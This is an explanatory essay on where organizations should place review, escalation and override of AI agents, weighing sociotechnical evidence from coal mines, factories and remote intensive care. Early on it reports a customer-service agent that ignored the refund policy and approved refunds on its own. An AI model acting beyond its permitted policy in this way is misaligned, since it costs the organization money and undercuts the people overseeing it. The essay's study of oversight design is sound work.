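# Where to place human oversight of AI agents in an organization

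## What has to be placed: review, escalation and override

Human oversight of AI agents means watching software that acts on an organization's behalf and stepping in when it goes wrong. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions with software tools towards a goal someone has set. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and run office workflows. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), identifies two factors that determine how much an agent can do. Its action-space is the set of tools and permissions it has, such as whether it can only read a customer database or also change it. Its autonomy is how far it chooses its own steps. IMDA also concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. An organization therefore has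 to choose who checks which parts of the agents' work, and what those people may do about it.

Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own, Digital Today reported. Suppose such an agent approves a 300-euro refund for a customer who had no right to it. Somebody has to notice, perhaps a clerk who reads the agent's decisions before the money leaves or an auditor who samples them at the end of the month. If the clerk notices but is unsure, because the goods came late and the policy doesn't cover late delivery, the clerk can pass the case to a team leader or the legal department. Meanwhile the agent keeps paying other customers. Switching it off may take a login that only the IT department has, and getting the 300 euros back may take a decision from finance.

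*Review* means checking an agent's plan, action or result, before or after it takes effect. *Escalation* means passing a case from the agent, or from the person first responsible, to someone with more knowledge or authority. *Override* is the power to stop an agent, change or reverse what it did, and decide when it may restart.

Different people can hold the powers of review, escalation and override, and override itself can be divided among several people. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical radiology department in which software reads scans. A radiologist who spots a wrong reading overrides it and corrects that patient's report. A clinical safety officer reviews the pattern of errors. A governance committee can restrict the software to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the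 problem to the vendor. The radiologist, the committee and the clinical lead each hold some form of override, and none of them could do the others' part very well.

### Five places for each power

The nearest place for oversight is with the person using the agent, who gave it the task or works beside it. The *local team* is next, made up of the people whose work the agent does or supports and their manager. A *central unit*, such as an AI operations group, a security department or a risk function, oversees agents for many teams. Senior management is above these. The supplier of the model or of the finished agent is outside the organization, and can often repair things that the customer's staff cannot access.

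For the refund agent, the powers and places might combine like this:

| Place | Review | Escalation | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person using the agent | Reads refunds before payment | Sends doubtful cases on | Cancels one refund |
| Local team and its manager | Samples the week's refunds | Decides cases the policy leaves open | Switches the agent off for the team |
| Central unit | Compares refund rates across teams | Takes cases that point to a fault in the agent itself | Cuts the agent's access to payments everywhere |
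| Senior management | Reads summary figures | Decides cases with large sums or legal exposure | Ends the use of the agent, or allows it again |
| Outside supplier | Watches the model's behaviour across customers | Receives reports of model faults | Repairs or withdraws a model version |

No organization needs to fill every cell, and published guidance leaves much of the choice open. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, Singapore's guidance recommends tying certain agents to a human user or a department that authorises what they do, which are rather different choices. IMDA also wants organizations to decide in advance which duties fall to their own staff and which to outside vendors.

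Organizations move these powers, often after something has gone wrong. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* recounts a failure that cost Amazon orders and revenue and involved advice an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon responded by having senior engineers do additional reviews of AI-assisted changes. These reviews may well catch the next bad change, but the wiki page will stay wrong unless someone also has the job of correcting it.

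### What sociotechnical research contributes

Who should deal with trouble in the work is a much older question than AI, and it has been a main concern of sociotechnical systems research, which studies workplaces as combinations of people and technology. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) gives a first-hand history of the field, which began in British coal mining. In 1949 Ken Bamforth, a former miner training as a researcher at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, where Eric Trist worked, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire. He reported that groups of men on a new seam swapped roles and shifts and managed themselves with very little supervision. In most other mines, mechanization had split the work into single-task jobs and left coordination to supervisors. The new seam had high output and low absence, and Trist concluded that a given technology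 does not dictate one way of organizing the people around it.

His colleague Fred Emery later gave the idea its standard name, *joint optimization*, which means designing the technology and the organization of people together rather than fitting one to the other afterwards. In Emery's view, trying to perfect either one alone leaves the whole worse off, because machines obey natural laws and people have purposes. Tavistock Institute's *Socio-Technical Systems* still describes the field this way, and includes supermarket self-checkouts and hospital wards among its examples. A retailer that starts using a refund agent before deciding who will check it is fitting the people to the technology afterwards.

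The groups in the new seam were *autonomous work groups*, teams of people that run a whole task and regulate their own work. "Autonomous" here describes the people, whereas in writing about AI it describes software. The two kinds of autonomy can easily conflict, since an agent that decides more may leave the team around it with less to decide. Trist adds that no group in an organization is ever completely autonomous, only "conditionally or semiautonomous", and many authors call these groups "semi-autonomous". The supervisor stops directing the members one by one and instead looks after the conditions at the group's boundary, so that the group can manage what happens inside it.

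In *Socio-Technical Design*, Mumford distinguishes a semi-autonomous group, which has the authority to decide but may lack the means, such as a good information system, from a self-managing group, which has both. A customer-service team that is allowed to stop its agent but cannot see the agent's logs is only semi-autonomous.

Another term from this tradition is *variance*, a departure from what the work should produce. For agents, the plainer word "fault" will do. Trist describes a method in which workers, technicians and managers list each step that changes the material or product, then look for the key variances, those that significantly affect output, quality or cost. They then make a table of who actually controls each one and ask which cross the group's boundary. The wrongly paid refund is a variance that crosses a boundary if customer service lets it through and finance discovers it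 a month later.

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, condensed the field's advice into a set of design principles in 1976. In Mumford's account there are nine:

1. Compatibility: the design process should match its aims, so a democratic workplace needs a democratic way of designing it.
2. Minimal critical specification: prescribe what is essential, and nothing beyond it.
3. The sociotechnical criterion: control a variance that nobody can eliminate as close as possible to its point of origin.
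4. Multifunctionality: groups need more skills than their daily routine requires, or they cannot adapt.
5. Boundary location: boundaries between groups belong at natural breaks in the work, and should not stop people sharing what they know.
6. Information flow: information should go first to the place where people need it for action.
7. Support congruence: management's own behaviour, and the support it gives, should reinforce the conduct the design calls for.
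8. Human values: good jobs are reasonably demanding, and offer learning, some decisions of one's own, social support and a future.
9. Incompletion: design never ends, because conditions change.

The third principle, *control at source*, bears most directly on where to place oversight. Problems should be prevented where possible, and the group that experiences any that remain should solve them rather than hand them to another group, such as supervision. *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*, an online summary of Cherns's paper, notes that he argued for this on grounds of efficiency and reliability rather than morality. Evidence could therefore support or undermine the principle. The sixth principle is close to a condition for the third, since a team cannot control a fault that only head office hears about.

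Under the principle of minimal critical specification, a central unit should set only essential rules for everyone. It might require that a person approve every refund above a certain sum, and leave each team to decide which person and at what time of day. The principle also requires somebody to specify everything that is essential. Cherns revised the list of principles in 1987. *ソシオ・テクニカル・デザインの原則の展開と今日的意義* (Morita [森田], 2007), a Japanese study of how the principles developed, gives a version with a separate entry for "power and authority". The addition suits agents because a team can easily be responsible for a system that it has no permission to stop.

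These are design principles, and they leave the particulars of any workplace open. They also come from settings where people could usually tell where a variance arose, which can be difficult with an AI agent.

### Layers of oversight, and the line between oversight and control

Gaube and colleagues start from the AI system and define human oversight as a deliberate activity for which the organization has to designate and train people, and give them the understanding to recognise a problem and the means to act on it. They separate the *task layer* (here the refunds, the agent, the clerks who work with it and the rules they follow) from the *oversight layer* around it, which they divide into at least three further layers.

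In *real-time oversight*, people halt, change or override single outputs before harm occurs, as when a clerk blocks a payment. In *systemic oversight*, people mostly work from accumulated data, over days or weeks, and change the system, the task or the organization. For example, an analyst might see refunds creeping up after a model update and have the agent's instructions rewritten. *Compliance oversight* enforces law and contracts. The paper's example is a hospital compliance officer who responds to patient reports by ordering that a model be retrained.

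A real-time overseer who detects a risk they cannot mitigate can escalate it to the systemic layer and ask for intervention there. The framework's positions are roles, so one person can fill several. For example, a radiologist who uses the software, corrects it and reports its odd patterns is both a user and an overseer.

The framework's layers sort the work of oversight by what people watch and what they change, but do not specify who does it. The framework does not require real-time oversight to be local or systemic oversight to be central. A company could put real-time oversight in a central control room, and a local team could keep its own figures and rewrite its own agent's instructions.

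The framework rests on modest evidence. It grew out of discussions at a 2025 research seminar, and its documentation template was tried on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that responsibility would become unclear between two formally designated overseers, so the exercise can find gaps on paper. The paper does not measure whether the exercise reduces harm, and it acknowledges that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many agents interact.

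*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "oversight" more narrowly. It reserves *control* for operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent failures. *Oversight* happens after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, and serves to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. The paper calls the two together "supervision". In these terms, a spending limit in the refund agent's software and a clerk's approval before payment are both control, while next month's audit is oversight.

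Manheim and Homewood admit that the line between oversight and control depends on where one draws the system's boundary. On an automated production line with a human inspector at the end, the inspector oversees the system if it includes only the machines, but is a control within it if it includes the inspector too. They leave this choice to management but say it is more than a matter of wording, and the refund clerk example shows why. If the clerk is part of the refund process, the clerk's misses are faults of that process, and somebody else has to look for them.

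Manheim and Homewood complain that regulators tend to conflate oversight and control, and Gaube and colleagues also use "oversight" for both. The wider sense is more useful for dividing up powers, because review can count as either. But, as in the narrower usage, oversight meant to prevent harm needs control. For example, an alarm that flags a strange run of refunds can't prevent harm unless someone who hears it can stop the payments.

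### Why "central or local" has no single answer

The central question is where each power should sit for each kind of fault, because review, escalation and override work too differently for one answer to cover them all. The value of review depends on its *catch rate*, the share of real faults that a reviewer or check detects, which depends heavily on what the reviewer knows. Escalation should end with someone who can settle the case. Override needs speed and reach, and the law may partly determine who must hold it.

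The kind of fault matters as much. Digital Today also reports on a beverage maker whose AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, until the company had hundreds of thousands of surplus units. Anyone on the factory floor could have seen that the labels were new. A *shared fault*, by contrast, reaches many teams at once because they use the same model, instructions or tools. If an error in common instructions makes the refund agent pay out too much in twelve countries, each team sees a few odd payments, and only someone who compares the twelve sees the pattern. Control at source does not automatically mean control by the local team here, because the source is the central unit's instructions or the supplier's model.

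Teams also differ in *task uncertainty*, which is how little they know in advance about the problems they will face and how to solve them. A team that handles routine returns can write most of its rules beforehand and might safely let others apply them, but a team that negotiates compensation after accidents probably cannot.

No known trial compares central with local oversight of AI agents. Most of the evidence for either comes from other kinds of work, and it applies only to the extent that AI agents' faults resemble the faults found there. Cherns's principle, for example, assumes that the people nearest to a variance can recognise it, but a clerk looking at one plausible refund may have no way to tell if it is wrong.

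## Weigh the evidence for control by the people doing the work

Cherns defended control at source as the efficient and reliable way to run a workplace, so it should improve output and reduce stoppages and absence. It often does, but the evidence comes from coal faces, factory machines and wastewater plants, and the results are much less consistent than the principle suggests.

### Two coal faces

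The most detailed comparison comes from the coal mines where the idea began. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revision of two chapters from their 1963 book, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces, long walls of coal that a team cuts away strip by strip. The faces were in the same seam at neighbouring pits and used the same cutting technology. The researchers chose ordinary faces where the men already organized their work in very different ways, rather than setting up an experiment.

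The work ran in a cycle over three shifts. Cuttermen undercut the coal with electric machines, and others drilled it and blasted it loose. On the next shift, fillers shovelled the coal onto a conveyor and propped up the roof as they cleared the face. Pullers then moved the conveyor and the steel supports forward while stonemen extended the tunnels. Late or careless work on one shift caused problems for the next.

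On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own pay sheet and responsible only for its one main task. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed a single group that shared its pay equally and was jointly responsible for the whole cycle. They rotated between tasks and shifts in a pattern they had worked out themselves.

| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
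| Cycles behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Cycles ahead of schedule | 0% | 22% |
| Time at the face spent on work outside the cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |

Much of the difference came from how each group on the conventional face treated the next. The pit paid cuttermen by the yard, so they didn't worry about coal they left behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers earned by the ton and took little care over how their roof supports would affect the pullers. Pullers left old supports lying in the track where the cuttermen had to work. The pit also paid for the extra work, so the group that inherited it had little reason to object. Trist and colleagues called this the "institution of made work". Work outside the cycle took 32 percent of the time, of which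 only 7 points had unavoidable causes and the other 25 were work that one group had made for another.

The single group on the composite face had good reason to avoid this. A man who left a mess lost money and might have to deal with it himself on a later shift. The group could also recover from trouble without help. A shift that finished early started on the next task, which on the conventional face was somebody else's job. When the cycle fell behind, the men worked faster or did the most crucial jobs first. The composite face ran for 65 weeks without losing a cut, while the conventional face ran for 12 weeks before it lost one and regularly needed extra men from outside to catch up.

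The two faces were not equally easy to work. Each man produced 3.5 tons per shift on the conventional face and 5.3 on the composite one, but the composite face had thicker coal, with more stone mixed in, and the conventional face had worse haulage. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each face could have produced under its own conditions. The 78 percent for the conventional face includes a full allowance for the poor haulage, and without the allowance it is 67 percent. They suspected that the allowance was generous, since the haulage was bad partly because managers kept taking men off maintenance to help faces that were behind schedule.

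### What the supervisors did instead

On the conventional face, coordination fell entirely on the officials. The deputies, the first-line supervisors, argued with the groups over what needed doing and what the pit owed for it. In one quarter the pay settlement involved 170 separate items, against seven on the composite face. Apart from legally required duties such as testing for gas, deputies spent nearly all their time on emergencies and bargaining. The overmen above them used the night shift, which was meant for maintenance, to catch up on the day's delays, and the neglected maintenance caused more delays.

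When the group regulated itself, the deputies could spend more time on safety and on what the face would need next. Their job moved to the boundary between the face and the rest of the mine. Trist later described this shift in the supervisor's role in general terms. Some found the change disconcerting and felt that their jobs had vanished, and one of the three overmen was in fact no longer needed. The colliery manager had more reason to be pleased, and remarked, "Now, I don't know that I have these faces in my pit."

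Managers had not seen much wrong with the conventional face either. The undermanager, the lowest official responsible for the whole cycle, was three ranks removed from the coalface. Both he and the colliery manager had recommended the seam to the researchers as a normal, well-run operation. They had got used to the delays. When Trist and colleagues first presented their results, managers tried to dismiss them as a special case. An organization that monitors its AI agents only through monthly totals could make the same mistake, because a steady level of rework looks normal to anyone who has never seen the work done without it.

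Both faces in the comparison had people on the spot, so it doesn't test them against people in an office. The 14 groups were as close to the coal as anyone could be, but they controlled only their own tasks, and most of the trouble arose between tasks. Being close to a fault therefore isn't enough. The group in control must also include both the people who cause the fault and the people who suffer its effects. If customer service runs a refund agent and finance cleans up its mistakes, giving control to "the local team" may just repeat the split between the fillers and the pullers.

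### One pair of faces, and different pay

Trist and colleagues compared only one conventional face with one composite face. They expected some overlap, with the best conventional faces outproducing the weaker composite ones, and they claim to have established the direction of the effect but not its size. That seems right, and nobody should expect a 17-point gain in output from reorganizing a customer-service department.

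The pay schemes are a harder problem. The conventional groups earned money from their own tasks and from clearing up after other people. On the composite face, 42 percent of what the men could earn depended on the output of the whole group. Shared pay, rather than self-regulation, might explain most of the difference in results, and the comparison cannot rule this out. The composite men had also learned several jobs and rotated among them, which may have helped on its own.

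Trist and colleagues made a second comparison that does hold pay constant, between two composite teams on adjacent panels of the same pit, in the same seam conditions. It shows that a self-regulating team can handle trouble well or badly, but not how much self-regulation is worth, because both teams regulated themselves. The men on No. 1 Panel mostly kept to one task and one place, while those on No. 2 Panel moved freely between tasks and places. No. 2 got slightly more of the available coal, by 2 to 3 percentage points, or only 20 to 30 tons a week. The teams differed more when conditions got worse. One-day absences then doubled on No. 1 Panel and hardly changed on No. 2.

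This was partly because the two teams dealt with delays differently. The men on No. 1 Panel tried to clear every delay within the shift that inherited it, because they didn't want to pass it on to their workmates. No. 2 Panel let a delay run over two or three shifts if that was easier. When the roof was bad, it also put its most experienced men on the crucial jobs and had enough of them to take turns. No. 1 Panel in effect applied control at source to each shift separately, which led to sickness and accidents among its men. It worked better for the whole team to take responsibility for the problem and decide who should fix it and when.

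### Machine operators who repair their own machines

Overseeing AI agents mostly means watching something else do the work, so in that respect it is closer to the factory jobs studied from around 1990 than to mining. *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance* (Wall, Corbett and colleagues, 1990) distinguished two ways to staff a computer-controlled machine. Under *specialist control*, operators run and monitor the machine and call a specialist, such as an engineer, when it goes wrong. Under *operator control*, they deal with most problems themselves. Specialist control was more common.

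The researchers followed operators of computer-controlled assembly machines as control moved from specialists to the operators. Downtime fell, especially on "high-variance" machines, which had more problems to deal with. The operators also got more satisfaction from the work itself and felt less pressure. Waiting beside a stopped machine for an engineer was probably stressful, which may explain why pressure fell even though the operators had more responsibility.

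The fall in downtime has two possible explanations, which lead to different advice. Operators may start repairs sooner because nobody has to fetch an engineer, or they may come to understand the machine well enough to prevent faults. Jackson and Wall (1991) tested these explanations with data from an earlier redesign, in which operators were trained in basic maintenance and fault correction.

Total downtime is the number of stoppages multiplied by their average length. Suppose a machine stops ten times a week for half an hour each time, or five hours in total. If operators save only waiting time, the machine will still stop ten times, but perhaps for 18 minutes each, and the total falls to three hours. If they prevent faults, it might stop only six times for half an hour each, which also totals three hours. A researcher has to count the stoppages separately to tell which has happened.

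Jackson and Wall found clear support for prevention, because the number of incidents fell. The operators used what they already knew about the machines and what they had learned in training to keep faults from occurring. The specialists took on a new role as trainers and advisers. Prevention adds to the case for local control, because a company could get much the same gain in speed by hiring more engineers or seating them closer to the machines, but preventing faults depends on the people who see the machine every day. They have to connect its faults with what came before them and be allowed to act on what they notice.

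Handing over responsibility doesn't always produce this. Leach, Jackson and Wall, in *Realizing the potential of empowerment* (2001), studied an initiative that had given operators of complex technology more responsibility for managing faults, without the expected rise in performance. The operators seemed to lack feedback, so the researchers arranged for them to get specific, timely information about the faults they could correct themselves. Operators then called out engineers less and less often, and machine use rose. Knowledge also spread more widely among the operators, and expensive mistakes became less likely. The operators reported no change in motivation, so they had apparently been willing all along but hadn't known enough about which faults were theirs to fix.

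In Mumford's terms, these operators had moved from semi-autonomous to self-managing, because they already had the authority and now also had the information. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a regular list of the agent's errors that the local team could have prevented, perhaps by correcting an instruction or an outdated help page. The team could not tell what to change from a general accuracy figure such as "97 percent correct".

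### Workplaces where autonomy did little

Other field studies were less encouraging. Wall, Kemp and colleagues (1986) compared autonomous groups with conventionally supervised ones in a confectionery plant. People in the autonomous groups liked their jobs better, but they were no more motivated or committed and performed no better. The company saved money because it needed fewer supervisors, but more employees left.

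Lower cost is a weak justification for local oversight, because removing a layer of supervision can save money without helping anyone find or prevent more faults. A company that moves oversight of its agents to local teams and closes the central desk will see the saving at once, and the change will look like a success unless someone also counts the faults.

At a new mineral-processing plant, Cordery, Mueller and Smith (1991) found that autonomous groups had better job satisfaction and commitment than workers at traditionally managed sites, but the advantage faded with time. Turnover and absence were higher in the autonomous groups, whereas at the coal face autonomous groups had lower absence. Morgeson and colleagues classify both this study and the confectionery study as mixed evidence for team-based work. They also cite some positive studies and a negative one from 1987. They suspect that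 many companies, including some that didn't need such teams, adopted them because they were fashionable.

In many of these studies, it is hard to tell how much of any gain or loss came from the autonomous teams. Companies often introduce such teams along with other changes, such as new pay or equipment, and much of the manufacturing research took place at newly built plants. Even the positive studies are therefore weaker evidence for control by the people doing the work than they first appear.

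### Reviews of many workplaces

Reviews that combine many studies can average out the peculiarities of a single mine or factory, but not a weakness that most of the studies share. None of the reviews below separates the effect of controlling faults from the effects of everything else an autonomous team does.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Sociotechnical Interventions* (Beekun, 1989) is a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of results from separate studies, covering 17 studies. Productivity rose more where the interventions created fully autonomous groups than where groups were semi-autonomous or had no autonomy. It also rose more where companies added financial incentives, which lends some support to the suspicion about pay at the coal face. Interventions worked better outside the United States than inside it.

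Interventions that also changed the technology brought smaller gains in productivity and did less to reduce what Beekun calls escape behaviour, meaning the ways in which people withdraw from their work. Introducing an AI agent is such a change, so an organization that reorganizes its teams at the same time should probably expect smaller benefits than average. Beekun also found that the effect on productivity varied with the length of the intervention in a curved pattern, which he took as evidence against a "Hawthorne effect", a temporary improvement that occurs because people know they are being studied. With only 17 studies, however, each of these comparisons rests on a handful of workplaces, and the conditions may well have overlapped. For example, the companies that granted full autonomy may also have been the ones that paid workers for it.

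*How work redesign interventions affect performance* (Knight and Parker, 2019) reviewed 55 redesigns introduced by managers. Performance improved in 39 of them and got worse in two, and the other 14 gave mixed results. That is a good record, but it covers five kinds of redesign, and many of the 55 had little to do with self-managing teams. The evidence was most promising for changes to individual jobs, such as more varied work or more responsibility, and for changes to people's relations with others at work. Knight and Parker found only "initial evidence" for autonomous work groups. The count also doesn't show how large the improvements were, and companies may be less willing to have failed redesigns written up.

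Knight and Parker identify three ways in which redesign improves performance: motivation, quick response and learning. Jackson and Wall's result favours learning over quick response, at least for machine stoppages. The feedback study also supports learning, since performance rose while motivation stayed flat. But quick response may still matter for AI agents, because an agent that is paying wrong refunds keeps paying them until someone stops it, whereas a stopped machine does no further damage while it waits for an engineer.

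The largest of these reviews, *Putting the Team in the Driver's Seat* (Ryu, Neubert and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2022), combined 415 effects from 69 studies of about 6,035 teams. Teams with more autonomy worked together better, both on the task and as colleagues, and this was linked to better performance and better attitudes to their work. These are associations, so part of the link may exist because managers give more freedom to teams that already do well. Routine tasks weakened the effect of autonomy on how a team handled its task, and through that on performance, but not its effect on how well the members got on.

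Ryu and colleagues also found that the influence of autonomy did not depend on how closely team members' tasks were linked. This is a little surprising, because links between tasks caused trouble at the coal face. Both findings can be true, since the miners' main problem was that 14 groups split a single connected job between them, while the meta-analysis looked at how connected the work was within teams. Still, the meta-analysis suggests that connected work alone is a poor reason to give a team more autonomy.

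### Task uncertainty

The finding about routine work fits an earlier explanation from organizational research. In *Empowerment, Performance, and Operational Uncertainty*, Wall, Cordery and Clegg (2002) drew on five fields, including quality management and human factors, and concluded that the value of giving employees control depends on how uncertain their work is. They argued against treating employee control as a general way to improve performance.

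When a team can write its rules beforehand, giving it more discretion adds little because there is little left to decide. When problems are hard to foresee, no set of instructions covers them, and a manager further away can't take in all the details quickly enough to decide well. The people doing the work already know many of those details. They also learn from each new problem, which helps only in work where new problems arise.

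Some of the direct tests took place in wastewater treatment, where operators doing the same kind of job may face quite different amounts of unexpected trouble. Wright and Cordery (1999), in *Production Uncertainty as a Contextual Moderator of Employee Reactions to Job Design*, found that this uncertainty changed the relationship between how much control operators had and how they felt about their work. That result concerns feelings, and the confectionery plant showed that feelings can improve when performance doesn't.

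A later study by Cordery, Morrison and colleagues (2010), *The impact of autonomy and task uncertainty on team performance*, followed 17 wastewater teams over time and found that the effect of autonomy on their performance depended on task uncertainty. With so few teams, a couple of unusual plants could affect the result. Several studies in this literature also share the same few researchers. Wall worked on the assembly-machine study, the 2002 argument and the wastewater teams, and Cordery on most of the rest. Agreement among their studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be. The meta-analysis by Ryu and colleagues provides more independent support, because it came from a different group and drew on many more workplaces. Its result on routine tasks agrees with the larger gain that Wall and colleagues found on high-variance machines.

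How long a team lasts also seems to matter. In a paper on teams that do knowledge-intensive work, such as product design, Haas (2010) notes that autonomy appears to benefit stable, full-time teams but doesn't necessarily benefit temporary project teams. This makes sense if prevention comes from learning, since a project team may break up around the time it begins to recognise its recurring faults. A group that borrows an AI agent for a three-month project may be in the same position.

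Local control has decent support when a lasting team faces problems that nobody can specify beforehand, and the team can see those problems, has the means to deal with them, and suffers the consequences if it doesn't. The case is weak for routine work. A company that sends the same standard invoices through an agent every week might lose very little by having someone elsewhere set the rules and check the results. The studies show that there is less to gain from local control in such work, but they don't show that it is harmful.

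### When the agent works and people watch

None of this research involved AI agents, so applying it to them is inference. The assembly-machine study is the closest parallel. Under specialist control, the operators ran the machine, monitored it and called somebody when it failed, which put them in the same position as people who watch an agent. Performance improved when they could also deal with the faults. This is evidence against an arrangement in which local staff can only raise an alarm and wait for the AI department. It is much weaker evidence about detecting faults.

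A stopped machine is hard to miss, unlike a plausible but wrong refund. The machine studies measured only stoppages and downtime, so they contain no estimate of how many silent faults an operator would have noticed. Giving the local team authority can't help it catch faults that it can't see from where it sits. The miners' faults were also easy to see. When a shift found coal left on the face, the miners knew that something had gone wrong and which job was unfinished.

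Faults also become harder to prevent, because the people doing the work often can't change the cause. An operator with some training could adjust the machine or look after it better. A clerk working alongside a refund agent can cancel a payment, but may have no say over the agent's shared instructions or the supplier's model. If the clerk can't get the cause changed, the job becomes endlessly clearing up faults that somebody else produces, as Trist and colleagues saw on the conventional coal face. The organization may pay for this work without noticing, as the pit did, if it counts corrected refunds as useful output. A local team has something like operator control only if it can change the agent's instructions and reference material for its own work, or can oblige the people who own them to respond.

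People also learn less from watching work than from doing it. The operators who prevented faults used knowledge they had gained from handling the machines. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how people who only monitor can lose the skill they need to step in. A team that dealt with its customers directly until last spring may know them well today but much less well in three years. The case for local control could therefore weaken slowly even if nobody changes the arrangement.

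Agents also complicate the argument from task uncertainty. If an agent takes over the routine cases and leaves people with the odd ones, the remaining work is more uncertain than before, which by Wall, Cordery and Clegg's argument favours giving the team more control over it. But the agent is also a source of uncertainty, because it may behave differently after a model update or fail on a case that resembles many others it got right. The local team usually knows enough to judge an unusual customer but not unusual behaviour by the agent. A specialist who has seen the same agent in twenty departments can judge its behaviour better, but knows less about the customers. In the mines and factories, the people who knew the work mostly knew its faults too, but an organization that uses agents may need different people to understand the work and to recognize the agent's faults.

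## Weigh the evidence for control by a central unit

A central unit sees many teams' agents at once, so it is well placed to notice a fault they share. It may also be able to fix the cause for every team by reverting to an earlier version of the model or correcting the shared instructions.

Expertise is scarce as well. Few people can read an agent's logs and tell whether a fault came from a bad instruction or a flaw in the model, and an organization with thirty teams is unlikely to find thirty of them. Working centrally also gives these specialists more practice, since a specialist assigned to one team might see a serious fault only once a year.

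A central unit may also be more independent. A manager whose bonus depends on closing 500 cases a day will be slow to switch off the agent that closes 400 of them. The cuttermen, who were paid by the yard, similarly left coal behind. A risk department doesn't share the manager's target, but it has targets of its own. If senior management judges an AI unit by how many departments adopt agents, the unit has at least as much reason as the manager to overlook trouble. A security department that is blamed for every incident but never for lost business may stop agents too readily. Moving oversight to head office therefore doesn't make it independent unless somebody also examines what head office rewards.

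### Intensive care watched from a distance

The best comparable field evidence comes from hospitals. In a tele-ICU, specialists at a remote centre monitor patients in several intensive care units through video and electronic records, and advise or direct the bedside staff. As with AI agents, trouble can develop quickly, specialists are scarce, and the people on the spot know things that remote specialists can't see on their screens. Studies of tele-ICUs compare local care plus a remote centre with local care alone, so they measure what a central layer adds but not how well it would work by itself.

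One of the most favourable results comes from an American academic medical centre. *Hospital Mortality, Length of Stay, and Preventable Complications Among Critically Ill Patients* (Lilly, Cody and colleagues, 2011) compared 1,529 patients treated before the hospital introduced remote monitoring with 4,761 treated afterwards. With monitoring, patients left intensive care sooner, and their odds of dying there were 63 percent lower after adjustment for how ill they were and how well staff followed best practice. Better adherence to best practice therefore doesn't explain the whole difference. However, the hospital also reengineered its care processes when it introduced monitoring, and medicine may have improved in other ways between the two periods, so an effect this large probably has several causes.

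A randomized trial found no such benefit. In *Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients*, Pereira, Noritomi and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 30 Brazilian intensive care units to carry on as usual or to receive support from a remote specialist. None of the units routinely had daily rounds led by a certified intensive-care specialist, so they had plenty to gain. The remote specialist led rounds by video with the local team and met the unit's leaders monthly to discuss its performance figures. The trial covered 17,024 patients, including 1,794 from a baseline period before the support began.

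Patients stayed an average of 8.1 days in the units with remote rounds and 7.1 days in the others. After adjustment, stays were 8.2 percent longer with remote rounds, but the confidence interval ran from 5.4 percent shorter to 23.8 percent longer, so chance could explain the difference. Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises medical trials, reports that hospital death rates were similar, at 41.6 percent with remote rounds and 40.2 percent without.

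Nearly three quarters of the patients in the trial's main period arrived after the COVID-19 pandemic began. ISGlobal, a Barcelona research institute, notes that the pandemic may have strained the units, but that it isn't clear why it would have affected the two groups differently. Length of stay also depends on whether another ward has a free bed, which a remote doctor has little control over.

Other randomized evidence is no more encouraging. *Telemedicine in adult intensive care* (Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies. Only three were randomized, and none of them showed a benefit. One found more deaths with remote care, probably because sicker patients received it. Among the non-randomized studies with suitably adjusted figures for deaths in intensive care, three favoured remote care and three found no difference.

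A central unit may also improve the figures it monitors more than the results that matter. In a trial around Berlin, remote support made staff follow agreed performance measures more closely but did not directly improve patients' outcomes, according to the *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*, written for a later Brazilian study.

*Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes*, a before-and-after study of 2,823 patients, also reports that deaths in the intensive care unit fell from 7.9 to 3.8 percent. Deaths in the hospital as a whole fell only from 8.8 to 6.9 percent, which could be chance. By subtraction, deaths after patients had left the unit rose from 0.9 to 3.1 percent, so part of the unit's improvement may have been a change in where patients died. A central AI unit could similarly overstate its success if it counted refunds with complete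 paperwork without checking whether the customers were owed the money.

### Did the remote staff need more authority?

The remote doctors in the Brazilian trial could only advise, which might explain why they made no difference. *Decision-Making Authority During Tele-ICU Care Reduces Mortality and Length of Stay* (Kalvelage, Rademacher and colleagues, 2021) combined 20 studies with 477,637 patients. When remote staff could make treatment decisions, the risk of dying in the unit was 18 percent lower than under standard care, but remote care had no advantage when they only gave expert advice.

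This is suggestive, but "reduces" in the title is too strong. The two sets of results come from different studies, and a hospital that gives a remote centre authority may also give it better equipment or have it watch patients round the clock. Pscheidl and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, looked for studies comparing different forms of remote care and found none. They also thought the existing studies were too different to combine.

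*Managed Critical Care* (2023) studied American hospitals where the bedside doctor decided for each patient whether remote staff could act only in emergencies, could also apply agreed best practice, or had full authority to intervene. Among almost 70,000 patients who stayed in one category throughout, the odds of death were 25 percent higher when remote staff could do more than respond to emergencies. The likely reason is that bedside doctors gave remote staff more authority over patients who were getting worse. The analysis adjusted for a severity score, but patients with similar scores on admission can have very different outcomes.

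*An evaluation of the impact of the implementation of the Tele-ICU* found lower mortality after a hospital system introduced continuous remote care, although the doctor on site still made the final decision on treatment. The figures are unadjusted, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that continuous watching could matter even when the people watching don't make the final decision.

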